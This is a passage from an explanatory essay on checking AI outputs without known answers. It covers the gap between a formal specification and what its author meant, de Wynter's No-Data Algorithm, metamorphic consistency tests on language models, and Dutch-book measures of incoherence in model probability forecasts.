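The formal statement may still not match the intended one. Suppose someone wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and formalises this as "for every N there are primes p and q, both greater than N, that differ by at most 2". This allows p and q to be the same prime, so it follows from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The computer would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, and a reader who saw only the original request would think it had verified something much harder.

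Programs have the same problem. A specification might require a leap-year function to accept exactly the years divisible by 4 and not by 100. A program can provably meet this specification and still reject 2000, which was a leap year. Sankar (1989), in *Automatic Runtime Consistency Checking and Debugging of Formally Specified Programs*, studied how to check automatically whether a running program matches its specification, assuming that the specification describes the intended behaviour. Even Freivalds' test depends on an assumption of this kind. In the example above, BA is [0 1; 1 1], so a user who meant BA but typed AB would get a certified answer for the wrong product.

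Formal verification therefore moves the uncertainty from the answer to the specification. This is often an improvement, because a person can read a one-line statement more carefully than a 10,000-line proof, and can test the specification on cases with known answers, such as the year 2000. But the proof can't show whether the specification matches what its author meant.

### The No-Data Algorithm

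Most language tasks have no formal specification, but they may have a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, which uses a rubric to decide whether to trust a model as a labeller when no labels exist. Its structure comes from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party answers random challenges to convince another that it knows something.

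The main assumption is that an item's correct label depends only on how it scores on the rubric. Write C(x) for the list of yes-or-no verdicts that the rubric gives on item x, and σ for the rule that turns those verdicts into a label, such as a majority vote. The correct label is then f(x) = σ(C(x)). The model under test, called the evaluator, claims to know f. For each item, it plays several rounds against a verifier:

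1. The evaluator produces a new item x′ that resembles x, along with a label.
2. The verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One requires x′ to get the same verdicts as x, so that C(x′) = C(x). The other requires every relevant part of x to have a counterpart in x′ that scores the same on each criterion, with compound criteria split into their clauses.
3. If x′ fails the challenge, the evaluator fails on that item. Otherwise the next round begins.

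The evaluator's success rate is the share of items on which it passes every round, and de Wynter treats this rate as the measure of trust. The algorithm can also flip labels after a failure, but this has little effect on the success rate.

De Wynter's stated guarantee is that an evaluator that knows the labels always passes, while a lying one passes r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ. Both guessing and unfounded confidence count as lying. The experiments use three rounds, so a lying evaluator should pass on one item in 64. De Wynter argues that a lying evaluator can prepare for one challenge but not for both. But an evaluator that has prepared for one challenge passes whenever the verifier picks that one, which happens half the time, so the argument supports a bound no better than (1/2)ʳ, or one item in eight.

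More seriously, neither challenge tests the label. Both compare x′ with x, so an evaluator that can write a faithful paraphrase can pass them whatever label it gives. The theorem about the algorithm's accuracy avoids this problem by assuming that the evaluator lies on exactly the items it labels wrongly.

De Wynter's first experiment used binary strings, with criteria such as whether a string contains more than five 1s. The second involved West Frisian, a language with about half a million speakers and almost no labelled data. It used 1,015 prompts with GPT-4o's responses. Professional translators put these into West Frisian, and four native speakers labelled them. A response had to meet all six criteria in the rubric, which included being in West Frisian, being correct and not being cut off. GPT-4.1 served as both evaluator and verifier, with different prompts.

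In both experiments, de Wynter also tested evaluators using the wrong rubric. For West Frisian, that rubric required responses to be in Dutch and refer to Dutch culture as often as possible.

| Evaluator | Items | Evaluator's rubric | Accuracy of its labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (a simple classifier) | Binary strings | Right | 62.2% | 100% |
| o3-mini | Binary strings | Right | 99.8% | 81.3% |
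| GPT-4.1 | West Frisian | Right | 76.3% | 86–88% |
| Decision tree | Binary strings | Wrong | 54.2% | 4.8% |
| o3-mini | Binary strings | Wrong | 60.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | West Frisian | Wrong | 51.5% | 1% |

The success rate separates the right rubric from the wrong one more sharply than agreement among three models, which was 72% with the right West Frisian rubric and 37% with the wrong one. The success rate also fell to about 35% for a small Qwen model that had the right rubric but no known proficiency in West Frisian. These drops are useful warnings. But the verifier in the West Frisian test always applied the right rubric, so the 1% success rate with the wrong rubric shows mainly that the two sides were using different criteria, which a user who wrote both prompts would already know.

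Among evaluators with the right rubric, the success rate was a poor guide to accuracy. The decision tree mislabelled about 188 of 498 strings but passed the check on all 498, a success rate of 100%. If the stated guarantee had held, about three of those errors would have passed. De Wynter explains that the part of the system producing new strings could convince the verifier every time, and suggests reading low accuracy with a high success rate as a sign of an uninformed evaluator. Someone without labels couldn't see this sign, because they couldn't measure accuracy. Conversely, o3-mini labelled nearly all the strings correctly, but its success rate fell to 55.4% when it had to write new strings instead of picking them from a set.

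The West Frisian results must also include errors that the check missed. GPT-4.1 mislabelled 23.7% of responses but failed the check on at most about 14%, so at least about a tenth of all responses were mislabelled but passed.

### Whether language tasks meet the assumptions

The guarantee requires a verifier that applies the rubric correctly. A short program can do this for binary strings. For West Frisian, the verifier was another prompt to the same model, so it may share the evaluator's misunderstandings. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which studies how to combine the verdicts of several language models, warns that shared biases can remain even when agreement improves. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that using models as judges without reference scores ignores uncertainty about how good the judge is. De Wynter did choose prompts that worked well against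 the human labels before running the West Frisian test, but that step is impossible without labels.

The rubric also has to capture what makes an answer right. De Wynter accepts that confidence may otherwise be misplaced, and that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure". The West Frisian rubric was ambiguous, since one criterion required the response to be correct while another required it to follow the user's instructions "even if its answer is wrong". A verifier also cannot apply the correctness criterion unless it can already tell whether a response is correct, which is the original problem.

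If the verifier can apply every criterion and someone knows the rule σ for combining them, the verifier can work out the label without the evaluator. If nobody knows σ, the challenges cannot show whether the evaluator has the rule right, because they never use the label. De Wynter's July 2025 blog post *The No-Data Algorithm* calls the challenges "cryptographically secure", but the experiments do not support that description.

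Some parts of language tasks allow proof. A short program can establish whether a response stays under 200 words, or whether a quotation appears in the cited document. But deciding whether the quotation supports the response's conclusion takes judgement, and a verifier can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the response.

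## Consistency when the input is changed

An evaluator who cannot judge an answer may still know how a change in the question should affect it. Chen and colleagues built metamorphic testing on this idea in 1998. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. On a large map, it is hard to tell whether the program's route is the shortest. But the distance from A to B should equal the distance from B to A, so the tester can swap the points and run the program again. The tester can also pick a point C on the route and check that the distances from A to C and from C to B add up to the original total. Chen and colleagues used passed tests to generate new ones, on the assumption that the program still contained errors, whereas testers at the time usually made no further use of a test once a program had passed it.

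*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies that combine this method with language models. It describes four steps: choose an input, transform it as the relation specifies, run the model on both versions, and compare the outputs. In one example, a model that labels film reviews positive, neutral or negative must give the same label when "The movie is good" is changed to "The movie is excellent".

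### Tests that a constant answer passes

Suppose a model has the drawings of a bridge and must say whether the bridge can carry a 20-tonne lorry. Nobody has load-tested it. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as rewording the question, asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", or mentioning that the lorry is green. A directional test makes a change that can move the answer only one way. If the lorry weighs 30 tonnes instead, the answer may go from yes to no, but not from no to yes. A reversal test asks the opposite question, whether the lorry is too heavy for the bridge, so the answer should flip. Two useless models would do quite well:

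| Test | What correct answers do | Model that always says "yes" | Model that is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: reword, reorder the options, add the colour | Stay the same | Passes | Passes |
| Directional: raise the weight to 30 tonnes | Never go from no to yes | Passes | Fails if the bridge's limit is between 20 and 30 tonnes |
| Reversal: ask whether the lorry is too heavy | Flip | Fails | Passes |

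A model that always gives the same answer passes the directional test, because its answer never moves the wrong way. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from CheckList, an earlier framework for testing language software, in which adding a negative phrase to a negative review should not make the model's rating more positive. A model that gives every review the same rating always passes this test too.

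A model that accepts any lorry under 25 tonnes, whatever the bridge, passes all three tests. To detect this, the evaluator needs a sensitivity test, which changes something that must affect the answers and checks that they change. For example, if the model is given drawings of everything from footbridges to motorway bridges, its answers about the 20-tonne lorry should not all be the same.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) ran both kinds of test on four models that answer questions about microscope slides of human tissue. Rewording changed 8% to 23% of the answers, with no detectable change in accuracy. SlideChat was the most stable of the four, so it would have ranked first on the rewording test alone. But its accuracy was about the same when the evaluators removed the slide or substituted the wrong one.

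*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies both tests to school mathematics problems. One edit rewords and reorders the problem but keeps every number, so the answer should stay the same. The other changes one number so that the original answer becomes wrong, and the evaluators count how often the model still gives that answer. A model that has memorised the original problem can pass the first test but will fail the second.

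### What half a million tests found

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. The relations most often required the output to stay the same. They ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Of 561,267 tests, 18% failed. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 80% across relations and from 14% (GPT-4) to 21% (Hermes 2) across models.

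The datasets came with labels, so Cho and colleagues could also see whether the answer to the unchanged input was right:

| Task | Tests that failed | Original answer wrong, test passed | Original answer wrong, test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 12% | 21% | 3% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 17% | 23% | 6% |
| Rating sentiment | 25% | 13% | 5% |
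| Naming the relation between two entities | 32% | 57% | 30% |

Across all tasks, the original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and only about a quarter of those tests failed. The last row overstates the errors, because that dataset lists several possible relations for each text and the study picked one at random as the label. But even in question answering, a single test caught only about one wrong answer in eight. The model often made a similar mistake on the changed input.

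Many of the failures were also false alarms. Cho and colleagues examined 967 of them by hand (the paper's introduction gives 937) and judged that 62% were real faults. They took three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of failure count as much as common ones, and the share of real faults among all failures could differ. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty transformation. For example, one relation allows a misspelling that leaves the question readable, but the software turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile and still required the same answer.

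Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. For free-form answers, a small language model scored how similar the two texts were, but it often failed to match "unknown" with a differently worded admission of ignorance. In the relation task, "son" and "successor" both describe Charles II's relation to Charles I, but the software treated them as a conflict. Terragni (2026) accepts in *From Untestable to Testable* that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle". *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found the same problem in studies of prompt wording. It tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of their apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring methods that rejected correct answers if they were worded unexpectedly. When a language model judged the answers instead, the variation fell substantially.

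Repeating a failed test does not filter out false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed on all ten runs. Among the failures checked by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred on every run, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty transformations. This is probably because an error like "apitpul" stays in the input on every run, while a model's mistake may not recur.

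The software behind the study is available as a tool, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe in *LLMORPH*. A user supplies a model, a list of unlabelled inputs, a prompt for the task and a choice of relations, and receives a list of the pairs that broke a relation. In their example, the prompt gives GPT-4o one sentence, which says that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. It then asks what features glaciers form and tells the model to use only that sentence. GPT-4o answered "unknown". When the tool inserted random spaces into the input, which should make no difference, GPT-4o answered "cirque". The sentence doesn't say that glaciers make cirques, so "unknown" is right. (Glaciers do in fact carve cirques, so without the restriction "cirque" would be right.)

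By default, LLMorph asks the model under test to write any paraphrases the relations require. A model that misreads a question may write a paraphrase that fits its misreading and then answer both versions the same way. In the main study, Hermes 2 wrote the more complex transformations for all three models, including itself.

Zheng and colleagues identify the validity of the relations as a central problem for the field. Tests miss failures when a relation is too weak and raise false alarms when it is too strict, and the main study contains both kinds. One of its relations says that if sentence A implies B, and B implies C, then A does not contradict C. This is true but weak, since A must also imply C, and its failure rate rounded to zero. Another relation swapped two entities in an unequal relationship and expected the model to give the opposite relationship. It failed in 80% of tests, which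 Cho and colleagues attribute largely to texts that allow several correct answers.

Evaluators now also use language models to propose the relations. Zheng and colleagues warn that many of these proposals sound plausible but are invalid, so people spend less time inventing relations and more time checking them. They also note that many studies run each test only once or a few times, too few to tell a lasting fault from random variation.

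### Legal decisions in 2023

Fluri and colleagues applied an invariance test and a directional test to legal decisions, on which even experts may disagree. The invariance test used a small language model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded one fact in each of 500 cases, and the researchers checked by hand that its meaning had not changed. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only in some cases where the model had been close to undecided.

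They then reworded the fact with the most weight in the model's internal attention scores. This flipped half of the "no violation" predictions and 7% of the "violation" predictions. As with the search for inconsistent chess positions, the 50% figure does not estimate how often ordinary rewording would change a verdict.

For the directional test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects from their demographic details, reason for arrest and criminal record. The researchers made ten altered versions of each suspect by switching the charge between a misdemeanour and a felony or changing the number of earlier crimes. The model was inconsistent in 78 cases (5%), refusing bail to the original suspect but granting it to a version with a worse record, though a model that refused bail to everyone would have had no such inconsistencies.

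These models are now several generations old, but later ones have had related problems. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win in 500 hard questions from real cases. The models sometimes named a different winner when given exactly the same question again, even with randomness set to its minimum. An evaluator should therefore measure how often the verdict changes when the same question is repeated before attributing a change to rewording.

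Stable answers are not necessarily correct. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), on the use of language models to interpret legal terms, cites a finding that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in the prompt, but its answers still correlated poorly with human judgments.

### Changes that turn out to matter

These tests all assume that the evaluator knows how the change affects the right answer. Chen and colleagues point out that swapping the endpoints works as a test only if every connection on the map runs both ways. With one-way streets, the route back may be longer, and a tester who forgets this will report an error in a correct program. Ordinary language has many more such exceptions, and they are harder to notice.

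Racharak and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o said yes when asked whether Orange County, California, requires airplanes to be quiet, but no when "quiet" was replaced with "silent". They counted the changed answer as a failure. But both answers could be right, because a county can require airplanes to be quiet, while no airplane is silent.

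Added details can cause the same problem. GPT-4o said that a Boeing 737 could hold all the Chief Justices the United States has had. When Racharak and colleagues limited the question to *female* Chief Justices, it answered that yes, this would be impossible, which they present as a possible sign of gender bias. No woman had held the office at the time, so adding "female" left the group empty. "Yes, impossible" is still an odd answer, but a model could give it because the group was empty rather than because of bias.

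In another of their tests, "The traffic is heavy" went from negative to neutral when it became "She thinks the traffic is heavy". The edit adds a woman, but it also turns a complaint into a report of someone's opinion. Comparing "She thinks the traffic is heavy" with "He thinks the traffic is heavy" would have isolated the effect of gender.

Whether a change should affect the answer can also depend on what the evaluator wants the model to do. Replacing "good" with "excellent" should not change a sentiment label of positive, neutral or negative, but it should probably raise a numerical sentiment score. Cho and colleagues make the same point about "great" and "superb".

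In the bail experiment, the relation is easy to defend if the task is to decide who deserves release, since a worse record should not count in a suspect's favour. But Fluri and colleagues took their prompts from earlier studies that asked people or models to predict reoffending, and the relation is less certain for that task. Someone arrested for a large fraud might be less likely to reoffend than someone arrested for shoplifting, even though fraud is the more serious charge, so a model that predicted this correctly could fail the test.

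Each relation therefore states part of the intended task. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), which tests legal models, lists changes that should not affect a decision, including changes to demographic attributes, procedural background and irrelevant expert opinions. Writing such a list requires some knowledge of law, because the law determines which facts count. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) argues that models should ignore personal details only when they have no proper bearing on the answer, and that current models do not make this distinction well. For instance, a user's age is irrelevant to a question about commas but may be relevant to one about vaccines.

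### What evaluators can know without the answer

This might seem to make the method circular, since evaluators turned to it because they couldn't say what the right answers were. But they often know part of a task securely without knowing the rest. The order in which someone lists the candidates in an election does not affect who will win, and an evaluator can be sure of this without any idea who that will be. (The laws of probability supply further relations for forecasts.)

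*LGMT* (2026) takes its relations from formal logic, another secure source, so its transformations provably preserve which conclusions follow from the premises. For example, if a conclusion follows from premises that include "all birds can fly", it still follows when that premise is replaced with "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". We can know this without knowing whether the conclusion follows from the original premises.

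Paraphrases are less certain to preserve a question's meaning, but evaluators can screen them and measure how many are faulty. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used one model to paraphrase factual and mathematical questions. The researchers discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording, then any that failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining question pairs agreed that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning.

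The 13 models tested, none newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, still gave unstable answers. For the worst combinations of model and dataset, the result on the original question differed from the majority result across its rewordings for up to 23% of questions. Overall accuracy typically changed by less than five percentage points because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The few faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain most of these differences, since a single one will rarely change a majority.

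Strict screening of paraphrases narrows what a consistency test covers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which asks models to choose between, for instance, a dog and a watercolour left out in the rain, kept a paraphrase only if two judges accepted it on four criteria. Across 262 questions, the accepted paraphrases did not reliably change how often four models put the living subject first. The study limits this conclusion to similar paraphrases, since users will also phrase questions in ways the judges would have rejected.

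An evaluator can also make a doubtful relation secure by narrowing it. A bridge too weak for a 20-tonne lorry might still carry a 30-tonne one if the heavier lorry has more axles and spreads its load better. But if the question adds ten tonnes of cargo to the same lorry, loaded in the same way, a change in the answer from no to yes reveals an error. The evaluator needs to know something about how bridges carry loads to write this relation, but not how much this bridge can carry.

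## Coherence of probability forecasts

Evaluators can test forecasts against the laws of probability, which hold for every subject. Stated probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Correct forecasts are always coherent, whether "correct" means the eventual outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) or the best probability that the evidence supports. So if every question comes with the same evidence and the answers are incoherent, at least one of them is wrong.

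One traditional way to expose incoherent degrees of belief is to find a set of bets that the person would accept but that guarantees them a loss, called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone whose degree of belief is 0.51 in a statement S and also 0.51 in its negation. This person would pay $0.51 for a ticket worth $1 if S is true, and $0.51 for a ticket worth $1 if S is false. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so the buyer loses 2 cents whether or not S is true. If the two degrees of belief added up to 0.98, the bookmaker would gain 2 cents by buying both tickets from them instead.

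Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that Dutch books expose every case of incoherence. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem for events E₁, …, Eₙ with stated probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Two conditions are equivalent:

- No Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities.
- Some probability distribution gives each event Eᵢ the probability pᵢ.

The second condition implies the first because, if such a distribution exists, every set of bets at those prices has an average profit of zero under it, so no set can make a profit in every case. The converse is harder to prove, but it makes the test complete. If no distribution fits the numbers, some set of bets makes a profit in every case.

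### Measuring the size of a violation

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. They first list the outcomes ω₁, …, ωₘ, which are the finest possibilities that the events distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event Eᵢ happens in outcome ωⱼ and 0 otherwise. A stake of bᵢ on Eᵢ costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The measure is

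ℓ(p) = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The bettor chooses stakes to maximise the profit in the worst outcome. The total stake must be limited because otherwise the bettor could increase any sure profit indefinitely by scaling up the bets. Choosing the stakes under this limit is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly.

Their worked example concerns a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. A model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two smaller ranges add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each smaller range for 0.2611 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range for 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the payouts on the tickets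 bought and sold cancel out. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, about 0.011.

Andrews and Sarkar show that ℓ(p) is also a distance, the smallest δ for which some coherent forecast lies within δ of the stated probability on every event. In the example, adding 0.011 to each part and subtracting 0.011 from the whole makes the forecast coherent. To see why the guaranteed profit cannot exceed δ, let q be a coherent forecast within δ of p. Under q's distribution, the bettor's average profit is Σ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most δ because the stakes add up to at most 1, and a guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit. The minimax theorem implies that the bettor can always guarantee a profit equal to the smallest δ. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, traces the interpretations of ℓ(p) as a profit and as a distance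 to work by statisticians and logicians between 2002 and 2015.

Because correct probabilities are coherent, a profit of 0.011 proves that at least one of the three answers is wrong by at least 0.011. For an event and its negation, the measure is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, which is the d/2 bound for two numerical answers.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, limit the bettor's profit differently. Their bettor trades with a logarithmic market maker, which changes its prices as people trade. Someone who moves the price of an event from a to b earns log b − log a if the event happens, and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it does not. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The trader moves the first price to some r and the second to 1 − r, and earns

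- log(r/0.5) + log(r/0.4) if the event happens,
- log((1 − r)/0.5) + log((1 − r)/0.6) if it does not.

The two profits are equal at r ≈ 0.449, where each is about 0.0102. In general, for stated probabilities p and q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 0.5 and 0.6 this is −2 log(√0.2 + √0.3) ≈ 0.0102. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if V is at least 0.01, a threshold they chose to match this case.

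The two measures can rank violations differently. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 misses a total of 1 by 0.1, as does the pair 0.5 and 0.6, so the linear program gives both a score of 0.05. The logarithmic measure gives the first pair 0.057, more than five times its score for the second, because it weights the gap between 1% and 11% more heavily than the gap between 40% and 50%. That is appropriate if the forecast concerns a rare disaster, where the gap between 1% and 11% could change a decision that the other gap would not.

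### Forecasts of news and politics

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on forecasting in 2023. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording leaves the probability unchanged | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals never go backwards | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
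| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complex checks may keep revealing failures as models improve. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the difference between the two products that should be equal, so a difference of 0.04 counted as a strong violation. For a negation pair, the sum of the two probabilities had to differ from 1 by 0.2.

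Paleka and colleagues introduced their measure partly to put all rules on one scale. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions written by a language model from news articles, all of them about events between May and August 2024. GPT-4o combined these into sets of related questions, and another model call rejected sets that did not have the intended logical structure. The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most answered 500 sets for each of ten rules, one question at a time.

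The events had already happened, so the researchers could also calculate Brier scores. The table gives the correlation, across forecasters, between average violation and Brier score. A positive number means less coherent forecasters were less accurate. The last two columns show how often o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed each rule.

| Rule | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, site | o1-mini failures, news |
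|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording leaves P(A) unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
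| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | | |

The correlations range from 0.92 to −0.36, and many are too uncertain to interpret. The plots show 14 forecasters for the site questions and 12 for the news questions. With 12 independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and these forecasters are not independent, since several share an underlying model. The result also depends on the measure. Paleka and colleagues tried a second measure, based on how far the answers stray from those of a forecaster who simulates the world many times and counts how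 often each event occurs. With this measure, the last rule's correlation on the site questions was 0.77 instead of 0.20.

General ability explains part of the relationship, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. Incoherence correlated slightly more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49.

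The rules probably also differ because some are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, rewording and weighted-average rules. This forecaster passes seven of the ten rules, since 50% also lies within the limits for "and" and "or". It fails only the rule for "B but not A", where 0.5 would have to equal 1, and the two rules that multiply conditional probabilities, where 0.5 would have to equal 0.25 or 0.125. Those three rules have the three highest correlations on the news questions. A forecaster that answers 50% when unsure violates the other seven less without becoming more accurate. The pattern is less clear on the site questions, where the "B but not A" rule has a correlation of only 0.20.

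Some of o1-mini's failures probably come from faulty question sets. Forecasting questions have detailed conditions for settling them, and Paleka and colleagues say that writing matching conditions for a combined event is difficult. If a question and its supposed negation both leave out a possible outcome, such as a postponed election, their probabilities need not add up to 1. But a very large share of the sets would have to be faulty to explain failure rates above 50%.

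The same method works on forecasts that nobody can score yet. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar avoided faulty question sets by building their events from numbers. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. For each of these 100 stock-days, they gave a model the previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked for probabilities about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1 standard deviation, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model gave its probability for each event in a separate session, as it would if the questions came from different users.

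GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, had the lowest average profit of the 15 models, at 0.0021. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. These profits are small, but they are too large to be rounding errors, because the models answered to four decimal places and rounding can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, at 0.1994, so on a typical stock-day at least one of its 14 probabilities was off by about 20 percentage points. Much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell between these two, so coherence on this test did not simply follow general ability.

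Accuracy varied far less than incoherence. Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while the highest profit was almost 100 times the lowest. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could separate 101 by incoherence but only 32 by Brier score. The two rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This may be partly because next-day returns are very hard to predict, so the best available forecast stays close to how often each range occurred in the past. Random departures from that forecast make a model both less coherent and less accurate, and the models have little real foresight that could weaken this relationship. Andrews and Sarkar caution that their results may not carry over to other domains. It is also unclear what a correlation across models implies about any one answer.

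They also found more incoherence when the events had richer logical links. Adding questions about two stocks at once raised GPT-OSS-120B's average profit by 0.0024. Extra questions can't lower this measure, so a separate test kept the number of events fixed. Profit was still higher for sets in which the joint events added up to one of the single events. A profit figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of events used to compute it.

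The wording of the request had large effects too. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes from the person asking, and at least six of the seven significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. They included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases, up to roughly tenfold, came from a note that the person felt optimistic and one that gave a gut estimate of 70%. Even a model that treated the person's optimism as weak evidence about the stock should have given coherent answers, because the same note accompanied all 14 questions.

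Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced incoherence, but adding a news headline about the company increased it, as did instructions to start from the past frequencies and then apply judgment. In a study of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that probabilities were close to coherent when all the questions used one format, but bets that combined formats, or a claim and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15.

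Asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only modestly, and 95% of answers were identical all five times, so repetition does not explain the improvement. A model that sees the whole list can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up. The joint query helps a user who needs all 14 numbers, but it is a poor test of coherence when users ask one question each, because it shows the model the relations being tested.

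Andrews and Sarkar repeated the exercise for returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, for which no one can yet calculate a Brier score. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each more than three times the next-day figure.

### What a coherent set of answers has passed

Andrews argues that representation theorems remove the worry that an evaluator who tests ten rules might have caught something with an eleventh. A representation theorem says that behaviour satisfies certain conditions if and only if some well-defined objective, such as a probability distribution, could account for it. If the linear program finds a profit of zero, then by de Finetti's theorem some distribution gives every event exactly the probability that the model stated. That distribution obeys every law of probability, including laws that the evaluator never thought of, so no further test of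 the same answers can reject them as irrational.

Checking a few events at a time does not offer this guarantee. A model might give a 50% chance of a "yes" in each of three referendums and a 100% chance that any two of them will have different results. Each pair passes the check, since two referendums can have opposite results. But each result is either yes or no, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. The bettor can sell the model a third of a ticket on each of the three differences, collect 1, and pay out at most two-thirds.

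The guarantee covers only the answers that the evaluator collected. For example, a 30% chance of rain on Monday and a 40% chance on Tuesday are coherent, but adding an 80% chance of rain on at least one of the two days makes the set incoherent, because that chance can be at most 70%. Andrews also recommends assigning the model a single role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

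Computation also limits the guarantee. The linear program needs a list of every possible outcome. Fourteen events about one stock require only four outcomes, but 30 unrelated referendums have more than a billion combinations of results. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large case. Checks that cover at most k events at a time remain manageable if k is small, but they miss conflicts like the one between the three referendums.

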